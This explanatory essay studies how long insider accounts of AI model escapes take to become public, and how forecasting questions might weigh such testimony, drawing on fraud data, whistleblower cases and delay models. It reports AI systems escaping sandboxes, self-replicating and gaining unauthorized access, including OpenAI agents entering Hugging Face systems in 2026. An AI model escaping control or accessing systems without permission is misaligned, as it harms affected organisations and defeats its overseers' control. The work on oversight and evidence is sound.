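In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of the New York Times story that broke the news, reports that executives told employees about the breach at an all-hands meeting in April 2023. They decided against telling the public because the hacker had taken no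 information about customers or partners. They also thought the hacker was a private person who, as far as they knew, had no connection to another country's government, and they did not inform the FBI.

A person committed this theft, so it is not evidence of how often models escape. But it is a good case for studying the lag, because the dates are known and the staff all learned of the incident at about the same time.

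Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager who worked on preventing serious harm from future AI, responded with a memo to the board arguing that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024. He said the company told him it was for leaking other information, but that the real motive was political. An OpenAI spokesperson said that his concerns did not lead to his departure and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

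Aschenbrenner alluded to the breach on a podcast shortly before the details came out. The Times published them on 4 July 2024, about 15 months after the all-hands meeting; Fortune (2024) helps establish the date. The story relied on two anonymous sources and does not identify Aschenbrenner as one of them. His dismissal and podcast remarks may have prompted reporters to ask questions, but that is a guess. Only four days later, a spokesperson told the news site TechRepublic that OpenAI had informed its board and employees the year before and had fixed the underlying problem, according to Vumetric's *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (2024).

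Nearly all of the known delay therefore came between the staff meeting and when somebody gave a reporter the details. Aschenbrenner's memo to the board about his security concerns didn't inform the public. The story appeared six weeks after OpenAI released former employees from their nondisparagement promises, but the timing may be a coincidence, particularly if the two sources still worked there.

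Fear is not the only possible explanation for the 15-month delay. Many employees probably thought that the company had dealt with the problem and that the public didn't need to know about a break-in to a discussion forum. But a forecasting question on whether anyone would hack OpenAI's internal systems in 2023 would have resolved No at the end of that year for lack of public evidence, although the company's whole staff had heard about the hack in April.

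### Older cases in other fields

The US Public Health Service began observing African American men with syphilis in Alabama in 1932, in what became known as the Tuskegee study. It kept withholding treatment after doctors learned in the 1940s that penicillin cured the disease. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service in San Francisco, objected to his superiors in 1966 and again in 1968, but they continued the study. He took the story to the Associated Press, which published it in July 1972, nearly six years after his first complaint.

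In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist Grimes counts 25 years of concealment for the Tuskegee syphilis study, from 1947 to 1972. For about three-quarters of that time, no insider objected persistently. The delay did not depend on secrecy, since the researchers had described their work in medical journals.

Frederic Whitehurst, an FBI scientist, wrote several hundred letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997 about unsound forensic methods. Grimes dates the exposure of the scandal to 1998, six years after the letters began. Like Buxtun, Whitehurst decided early to speak up, and most of the delay came from his superiors ignoring him.

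Sherron Watkins, a vice president at the energy company Enron, warned its chairman about the accounts in a memo in August 2001. Congressional investigators released the memo the following January, when Enron was already bankrupt. Five months is short compared with the other cases, but the memo became public because the company had collapsed. These cases are famous partly because the wait was outrageous, so they can't show the typical delay.

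### How long misconduct stays hidden

*Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), has better data on typical cases. It covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their own organisations, in 143 countries and territories. Fraud examiners investigated these cases between January 2024 and September 2025. The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. A third were detected within six months, and 5% lasted more than five years.

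Seniority helped people hide fraud, which went undetected for a median of 8 months when the culprit was an ordinary employee and 23 months when it was an owner or executive. An AI company's leaders would have similar advantages if they wanted to conceal an escape, since they control the records and the investigation. The median was 11 months at organisations with a hotline or other formal way to report and 17 months at those without, though some of that gap may come from other controls at the organisations with hotlines.

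Tips from employees exposed about 24% of the frauds, slightly more than in the 2024 edition. But the durations measure only how long the organisation took to find out, and the public may never hear of the fraud. After discovering a fraud, organisations alerted law enforcement in 27% of cases and the media in only 1%. The sample also leaves out undiscovered frauds.

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal to estimate how many frauds stay hidden. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed US companies. From late 2001, these companies faced new auditors, suspicious reporters and short sellers, who profit when a share price falls. The paper compares how often frauds that had begun before the scandal were discovered at these companies and at others. If Andersen's clients had been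 no more dishonest than other companies, the difference shows how much fraud ordinary scrutiny misses.

The economists' best estimate is that a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. The true share is probably lower, because even intense scrutiny misses some frauds. The estimate varies with the definition of fraud, from 29% for cases that auditors detected to 52% for cases in which the SEC took action. It also depends on the assumption about Andersen's clients, which the economists support with earlier research that found its audits were no different in quality from other firms'. Most of the frauds counted are allegations that companies settled without a court deciding whether anyone intended to deceive.

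The same economists' earlier study, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, credits employees with 17% of the 152 cases that someone other than the company revealed. If a third of frauds come out and employees reveal 17% of those, employees expose only about 6% of all large corporate frauds. This estimate is rough, because frauds that companies reveal themselves would lower it, while secret tips from employees to reporters, which the economists could not always detect, would raise it. They also found no evidence that the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 led employees to reveal more. Their data end in 2004, so the law had little time to work, but the finding is still some reason to doubt that SB 53 will produce a rush of disclosures.

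### A model of the delay

If 30 people know about an escape and each has an independent 2% chance of ever speaking publicly, there is a 55% chance (0.98^30) that all of them stay silent and a 45% chance that at least one speaks.

Suppose also that the escape is equally likely on any day of a question that runs for 12 months. If somebody is going to speak, the first account appears after a delay with a median of six months. The delay is exponential, which means that half of the accounts appear in the first six months, half of the remainder in the next six, and so on. An escape on 1 January that somebody will eventually reveal has a 75% chance of coming out by the end of the year, whereas one on 1 October has a 29% chance. The average over the whole year is:

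1 − (1 − 2^(−12/6)) / (ln 2 × 12/6) = 46%

Multiplying 45% by 46% gives 21%, so insiders would make about one escape in five public before the question closed. Nobody has measured these inputs for AI companies, so it is worth seeing how the answer changes with them:

| Assumptions | Somebody ever speaks | The account appears in time, if somebody speaks | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 witnesses, six-month median delay | 45% | 46% | 21% |
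| 5 witnesses | 10% | 46% | 4% |
| 100 witnesses | 87% | 46% | 40% |
| Median delay of 15 months | 45% | 23% | 11% |
| Resolver accepts evidence for six more months | 45% | 73% | 33% |
| Resolver accepts evidence for 12 more months | 45% | 86% | 39% |
| Half the time nobody dares to speak, and otherwise each witness has a 4% chance | 35% | 46% | 16% |

Waiting another year for evidence helps about as much as having 100 witnesses instead of 30, and the question writer can't choose the number of witnesses. The table slightly understates the value of more witnesses because it uses the same delay for the first account however many people know. If each person who is going to speak has their own delay, with a median of six months, the first account will tend to appear sooner. The chance of an account in time is then 24% with 30 witnesses and 56% with 100.

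The six-month median may be optimistic. The forum intrusion took about 15 months to become public, and OpenAI took about 11 months to disclose the earliest of its six incidents. The exponential shape looks more reasonable. With a median of 12 months, it predicts that 29% of frauds end within six months and 3% last more than five years, compared with ACFE's figures of 33% and 5%. Very long delays seem to be slightly more common than the model predicts.

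Grimes built a related model to test whether large conspiracies could stay secret. If N people know, and each has a probability p of leaking in any year, the chance of exposure after t years is:

L = 1 − exp(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

He estimated p from scandals that did come out. For the FBI case he assumed that 500 people knew, and got a rate of at least 0.0245% per person per year. At that rate, 30 people would have only a 0.7% chance of leaking in a year. But he deliberately chose numbers that favoured the conspirators, and counted the FBI's whole forensic staff. If only the 28 agents he mentions as hair analysts had known, the rate would be about 0.44%, and 30 people would have a 12% chance of leaking in a year. The model with the 2% witnesses gives 34% for the first year after an escape, so it assumes insiders are more likely to speak out than even this higher rate implies.

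The two models also disagree about whether every secret eventually comes out. In Grimes's model it does, because the risk of exposure continues for as long as anyone knows, but in the 30-witness example 55% of secrets never come out. Grimes's cases can't settle the matter because all of them came out. His original formula was also wrong when the number of people who know changes over time. *Correction* (2016) replaced it with one that adds up the risk from each period, which would suit a lab where five people know in March and 50 know by June.

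### Witnesses who influence each other

The assumption that witnesses act independently is probably the least realistic one. They work for the same employer, have signed similar contracts and see what happens to colleagues who speak. In the last row of the table, which shows the effect of shared fear, the average witness still has a 2% chance of speaking, but the chance of an account in time falls from 21% to 16%. In the extreme case, where either all 30 speak or none do, it falls to about 1%.

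The forum intrusion suggests that shared influences affect whether employees speak publicly. If 300 employees had heard the news in April 2023, each with an independent 2% chance of speaking and a six-month median delay, the chance of 15 months without any public account would have been less than 1%. Either each employee's chance of speaking about such a mild incident was far below 2%, or the same pressures kept most of them quiet.

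A public account can also encourage others to speak. Suppose the first one raises each remaining colleague's chance of speaking from 2% to 20%. The chance of hearing from anyone is still 45%, because somebody has to go first, but about six of the other 29 would then follow. Insiders at AI companies seem to come forward in clusters. Coxon resigned publicly in September 2026, other former employees testified in October, and more than two dozen people spoke to Mills for one article in November. Several of them may have known for months what they told reporters that autumn.

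When several accounts appear close together, it is easier to find a second witness, but people who come forward after reading the first account may have unconsciously filled gaps in their memories from it. An investigator would learn most from witnesses who wrote down what they saw, or told a lawyer, before the first article appeared.

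## How a forecasting question can use insider testimony

If a forecasting question's writer excluded evidence from insiders, the question could resolve No even though an engineer had honestly described a model's escape, produced good records and spoken in time. Question writers have made very different choices about insiders, often in a phrase of two or three words.

### What existing questions accept

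Manifold, a site where people bet play money on questions that other users write, has some of the wording most favorable to insider testimony. Its question *By 2029, will there be a public "rogue AI" incident?* resolves Yes if a major AI that nobody trained to cause harm causes or attempts significant harm, and this "becomes public". It can also resolve Yes if the question's creator hears of an incident privately and is "legally allowed to use that information". If an engineer posted an account on X, it would be public, and the question could resolve Yes if the creator believed it. A private message might work too, unless it contained trade secrets that the creator had no right to use. Either way, the incident would have to involve significant harm or an attempt at it, so a model that escaped its sandbox and read some web pages probably wouldn't count.

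Other questions require more than a witness's word. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, which covers 2026, requires a "credible, documented incident" that causes more than $100 million in damage, and lists incident databases among its sources. Such databases often rely on news stories, so if a newspaper reported the engineer's account and a database listed the incident because of that story, a careless resolver could count one witness as two sources.

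Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce* counts only "a disclosure by one of" four named companies. The question is about hackers stealing a model's weights, but the same wording would suit a question about a model escaping. Under that wording, even good logs from the engineer could affect the answer only by embarrassing the company into an announcement.

On Metaculus, where people submit probabilities instead of placing bets, *Will it be confirmed before 2027* concerns whether OpenAI's agents took any of Hugging Face's model weights in the July 2026 attack. In September, 14 forecasters gave it a 7% chance. An insider's unsupported testimony probably wouldn't count as confirmation, so the 7% is an estimate of how likely confirmation is. A forecaster could consistently think it more likely than 7% that the agents took the weights.

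The vaguest wording is "credible sources". Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* resolves Yes if such sources report that developers tried to disable a power-seeking model of their own. Manifold's *Will an AI system self-replicate on the open internet* copies a Metaculus question that uses the same phrase. One resolver might consider a former employee a credible source and another might not. The fine print on self-replication removes some of this doubt by requiring evidence that at least one copy was running and had copied itself again, which an engineer could describe but would need logs to show.

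A question writer can also leave the judgement to a newspaper. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* reproduces the rules of a contract on Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet real money on events, under which the outcome is "verified from The New York Times". Journalists are good at checking claims, but a newspaper will usually report an engineer's claim as an allegation without confirming it. The resolver must then decide whether such a story counts as verification.

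### The case for accepting testimony, and the case against

A resolver who requires confirmation of insider testimony is less likely to resolve Yes for an event that never happened, but more likely to resolve No for one that did.

The best argument for accepting testimony is that the company holds the records. If only its confirmation counts, the company decides the answer to a question about its own failure. Microsoft denied Daniel Kokotajlo's claim about the Bing test in India, so a question that relied on Microsoft and closed in the month of the denial would have wrongly resolved No. Forecasters would also learn to predict what companies will admit instead of what their models will do. In July 2025, 14 forecasters answered Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) with a median date of July 2028. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face two years before that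 date, but forecasters might still not know if Hugging Face had kept quiet.

The best argument for requiring confirmation is that resolvers, who are usually volunteers or site staff, can't subpoena a server or question a witness under oath. Under a strict rule, two resolvers who disagree about an engineer's character will still give the same answer, and forecasters know in advance what they are predicting. Resolvers who wrongly answer Yes also accuse a named company of something it didn't do, possibly because one employee misread a test. If the question is titled "Will the company confirm an escape?" and the company doesn't, No is correct even if an escape happened. But the forecast misleads readers who take it as the probability of an escape.

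The earlier worked example illustrates the trade-off. Among 1,000 companies, 50 lost control of a model, and insiders produced 15 true accounts and about 9.5 false ones. Suppose independent records turn up for half of the true accounts and for 5% of the false ones, where, for example, a genuine log of a permitted test looks like evidence of an escape. Suppose also that companies confirm a fifth of the true accounts. These shares are invented too, and the table leaves out escapes that companies announce unprompted.

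| What the resolver requires | Correct Yes | False Yes | False No | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A detailed account | 15 | 9.5 | 35 | 44.5 |
| A detailed account and independent records | 7.5 | 0.5 | 42.5 | 43 |
| The company's confirmation | 3 | 0 | 47 | 47 |

The three rules produce similar total numbers of errors. Most errors under every rule are false Nos, because nobody spoke at 35 of the 50 companies, and no rule about witnesses can fix that. The choice of rule changes the number of false Yeses. If a false Yes is nine times as bad as a false No, accepting bare accounts is by far the worst rule, and the other two are almost equal. If companies confirmed a quarter of the true accounts instead of a fifth, demanding confirmation would be the best by a small margin.

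### How strong the evidence has to be

How sure a resolver should be before answering Yes also depends on how bad a false Yes is compared with a false No. Let a be the harm from a false Yes, b the harm from a false No, and p the probability that the event happened. Answering Yes is better when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × a, or equivalently when p is greater than a / (a + b). A resolver who wants to be 90% sure before answering Yes is treating a false Yes as nine times as bad as a false No.

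For a question with a 5% starting probability, the odds against the event are 19 to 1. To reach 90%, which is odds of 9 to 1 in favour, the evidence needs a combined likelihood ratio of:

(0.90 / 0.10) × (0.95 / 0.05) = 9 × 19 = 171

The engineer's detailed account, with its ratio of 30, falls well short. If independent records with a ratio of 10 support it, the combined ratio is 300 and the probability is 94%, which is enough. The bar moves a great deal with the starting probability:

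| Starting probability | Ratio needed for 50% | For 75% | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 297 | 891 | 9,801 |
| 5% | 19 | 57 | 171 | 1,881 |
| 20% | 4 | 12 | 36 | 396 |

An account backed by records would therefore fall short of 90% if the resolver had started from a probability of 1%. Two honest resolvers could read the same log, believe the same engineer and give opposite answers because they started with different views of the company. A rule that "the resolver must be 90% sure" doesn't prevent this. It is better for the question writer to do the calculation beforehand and list the kinds of evidence that would be enough.

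### A graded scale

Such a list could have five grades. The ratios are guesses consistent with the earlier example, and they assume that each account is about the event in the question.

| Grade | What it requires | Ratio | Probability, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | An insider calls the company or its models dangerous | 1.5 | 7% |
| Anonymous specific claim | An unnamed insider describes a particular event, or a named one repeats what colleagues said | 10 | 34% |
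| Named first-hand claim | An identified insider describes what they saw | 30 | 61% |
| Claim with records | Independent records support the insider | 300 | 94% |
| Confirmed or admitted | A court, regulator or outside investigator establishes the event, or the company admits it | Thousands | Over 99% |

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* similarly distinguishes indicators, which are behaviours that would be worrying if observed, from indications, which are documented evidence that models are behaving that way. Most general warnings are about indicators.

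The accounts described so far would fall on the scale as follows:

| Account | Grade |
|---|---|
| The 2024 "right to warn" letter | General warning |
| Jacob Coxon's resignation statement | General warning, from a named person who gave up equity |
| The two dozen sources who told Mills about unreleased models | General warning, since they identified no test or date |
| The anonymous count of tens of thousands of incidents | Anonymous specific claim, but only just, because it has examples and no dates |
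| The two sources on the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI | Anonymous specific claim, admitted by the company four days later |
| Kokotajlo on the Bing test | Specific but partly second-hand claim, later admitted as far as the model is concerned |
| William Saunders on OpenAI's access controls | Named first-hand claim, about security |
| The e-mails to OpenAI's executives | Claim with records, about poor monitoring |
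| Blake Lemoine on LaMDA | Claim with records of what the model wrote, but not of sentience |
| The attack on Hugging Face | Admitted by OpenAI, with no whistleblower |

None of the whistleblowers in the table made a named, first-hand claim that a model had escaped. The better-supported accounts are about other issues, such as lax security, so a resolver has to grade each claim separately.

An insider's account can also gain weight when documents support it. Coventry University gives the example of Meta, where outsiders could blame a "glitchy" bot for the chatbot behaviour described in press reports until an internal document showed that staff had approved the policy behind it. Documents matter especially for anonymous insiders, who make up 16 of the 22 whistleblower cases that AIWI has published. A resolver who ignored anonymous testimony would exclude most of those cases.

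### A sample clause

Suppose the question is whether, between 1 January and 31 December 2027, a model will reach the internet from a sandbox at a named company without the company's permission. The rules on evidence could be:

1. The event must happen by 31 December 2027, but evidence may appear until 30 June 2028. The resolver does not answer No before then.
2. An insider's account counts if the insider saw the event, its effects or the original records, and gives the system, the approximate date and what the model did. An anonymous insider qualifies if a journalist or lawyer has confirmed the person's job and access.
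3. The resolver answers Yes if a source that does not depend on the insider supports the account, including the claim that nobody had given permission. The source can be an original record that an outside expert has examined, a victim's records, a second first-hand witness, or the findings of a court, regulator or investigator who saw the original records.
4. The company's confirmation is enough, with or without an insider. Its denial counts only if it releases records that an outside expert has examined.
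5. If evidence that appears by 30 June 2029 would have changed the answer under these rules, the resolver reverses it. After that date the answer stands, and the resolver adds a note.

The rule on corroboration mentions permission because that is what an honest engineer is most likely to get wrong.

The six-month wait comes from the delay model, where it raised the chance that an account appears in time from 46% to 73%, if anybody speaks at all. But it also means that forecasters wait longer for a score, and people who have bet real money wait longer to be paid. Reversing a resolution is even harder for a real-money market, which can't easily recover its payouts. The market could leave the payouts alone and correct only the published record, which is what matters to anyone studying how well people forecast.

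Somebody must still judge whether two witnesses are independent, or whether an expert examined the right log. Many of the questions in *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) refer to a "resolution council", a group that would make a subjective judgement where fixed rules don't settle the question. A council of three people with some knowledge of AI testing would suit this clause, though they might be hard to recruit. The same document says that the line between a question fit for a tournament and one that nobody can resolve with reasonable effort is fairly arbitrary.

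### An account nine days before the deadline

On 22 December 2027, an engineer gives a newspaper a first-hand account, under their own name, of a model escaping on 12 March. The engineer was on call that night and names the server. The next day, the company replies that no model has ever left its test environment without permission. The question's period ends on 31 December.

If only the company's disclosure counted, the answer would be No as long as the company maintained its denial for eight days. If the event only had to become public, a resolver who believed the engineer could answer Yes before Christmas, and one who didn't could wait and answer No. Under the sample clause, the resolver answers neither Yes nor No, because the engineer's account qualifies but nothing independent supports it yet, and the company released no records with its denial.

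The denial is still evidence against an escape. Suppose a company would deny such an account 90% of the time if it were false and 50% of the time if it were true, since some companies would confirm a true account or decline to comment. The denial then has a likelihood ratio of 50/90, or about 0.56, and lowers the probability of an escape from 61% to 47%.

A forecaster should not answer 47%, however, because the question now turns on whether corroboration appears. If it appears for half of the true accounts and 5% of the false ones, the chance of a Yes is:

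0.47 × 0.50 + 0.53 × 0.05 = 26%

Because of the clause, the forecast is 26% when the chance that a model escaped is 47%, so anyone quoting the forecast as that chance would understate it by nearly half.

New evidence could settle the question either way over the next six months. In February, a colleague who was also on call that night might come forward with notes given to a lawyer in April 2027, long before the engineer spoke. With a ratio of 10, that would raise the probability to just under 90%. This is slightly below the threshold, but the inputs aren't precise enough for the difference to matter, and the answer under the clause would clearly be Yes. Or the company might release the settings of the test run, and an outside expert might find that the model had permission to browse. The answer would then be No, and the engineer would have been honest but mistaken.

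If no more evidence appears, the resolver must answer No on 30 June while thinking it nearly as likely as not that the escape happened. Cancelling the question and scoring nobody seems fair to the forecasters, but if resolvers cancelled every such case, the record would lose the events that were hardest to see, and forecasters would look better calibrated than they are. The resolver could also resolve at 47%, which Manifold permits, but then an unsupported account would change everyone's payout, and the resolver's guess about the engineer would become the answer. A plain No with a note about the engineer's account is probably better, especially as the resolver could reverse it later. If the company's logs came out in a lawsuit that October and showed the escape, the answer would change to Yes.

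### Witnesses who have money on the answer

Everything above assumes that the engineer has no bet on the question, which became harder to take for granted in 2026. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* summarises a Wired report that OpenAI fired an employee who had allegedly used confidential information to bet on prediction markets. The Information also covered the dismissal. Gizmodo adds that the data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as probable inside bets on OpenAI's products. In the 40 hours before OpenAI unveiled its web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date.

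In May, prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with fraud and money laundering. They allege that the engineer used confidential company information to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket, another real-money betting site (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). The alleged bets were on which people would top Google's list of search trends for 2025 (Fortune, 2026).

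Suspicious trading patterns can also mislead. Abrams (2026), in *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory*, examined a New York Times story about a Polymarket trader's winning bets on Senate races and found that the trader's wider history suggested other explanations. The reported bets by AI staff were on launches and search rankings, and none was on a loss of control.

Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* that under the main US federal rule, which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission enforces, trading on nonpublic information is generally unlawful only if the trader obtained or used it deceptively, in breach of a duty to its source. AI company employees usually have such a duty. Levin and colleagues distinguish the "informational risk" of trading on nonpublic information from "structural risk", which arises when a trader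 can influence the event itself.

A question that can be resolved by uncorroborated testimony creates a structural risk, because any insider can produce the evidence that resolves it. Roberts (2026) reports in *Prediction markets have sparked a golden age of insider trading* that Polymarket banned bets by people who can influence the outcome in March 2026, along with trading on stolen information or illegal tips. The Kalshi contract on research pauses goes further and bars anyone who holds material non-public information. Enforcing these bans depends on someone finding out who placed the bet.

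How much an insider could gain by lying depends on the clause. Suppose a dishonest insider spends $10,000 on Yes at 5 cents a contract, which buys 200,000 contracts that each pay $1 if the answer is Yes, and then invents an escape. If a detailed account is enough to resolve the question Yes, the insider collects $200,000. Under the sample clause, where a false account has a 5% chance of finding apparent support, the contracts are worth $10,000 on average, so the insider would only break even on average. But if the story pushes the price to 26 cents, the insider can sell immediately for $52,000 without waiting for the answer. Few markets on AI incidents are busy enough for this, since such a large purchase would drive up the price, and Manifold's use of play money removes most of the motive.

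Corroboration rules therefore protect the question's resolution but not its market price. The clause needs a sixth rule that requires witnesses to disclose any position in the question or a similar market, bars witnesses with a position from corroborating anyone else, and bars the resolver from holding a position. A disclosed bet shouldn't disqualify an account, because the witness may be telling the truth, but it does make a false account more likely. If the bet triples the chance of a false account from 1% to 3%, the likelihood ratio falls from 30 to 10, which is no better than that of an anonymous claim.

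Bets on No are harder to catch, because an employee who stays silent gives the resolver no statement to examine. Someone who holds No contracts has a reason to keep quiet about an escape, or to decline when the engineer asks for support.

Gizmodo reports that Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's chief executive, has defended inside bets because they give people a financial incentive to reveal information to the market. A sudden rise in the price might be the earliest public sign of an escape, but it would come with no date, system or witness, so it belongs with the general warnings. A resolver who treated the price as evidence would also be letting bettors influence the outcome of their own bet. For an engineer who saw the March escape, even a small bet would be a mistake. OpenAI forbids staff to use its confidential information for personal gain, including in prediction markets. SB 53 requires an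 employer to prove it had an independent reason for dismissal, and the bet would give OpenAI one.
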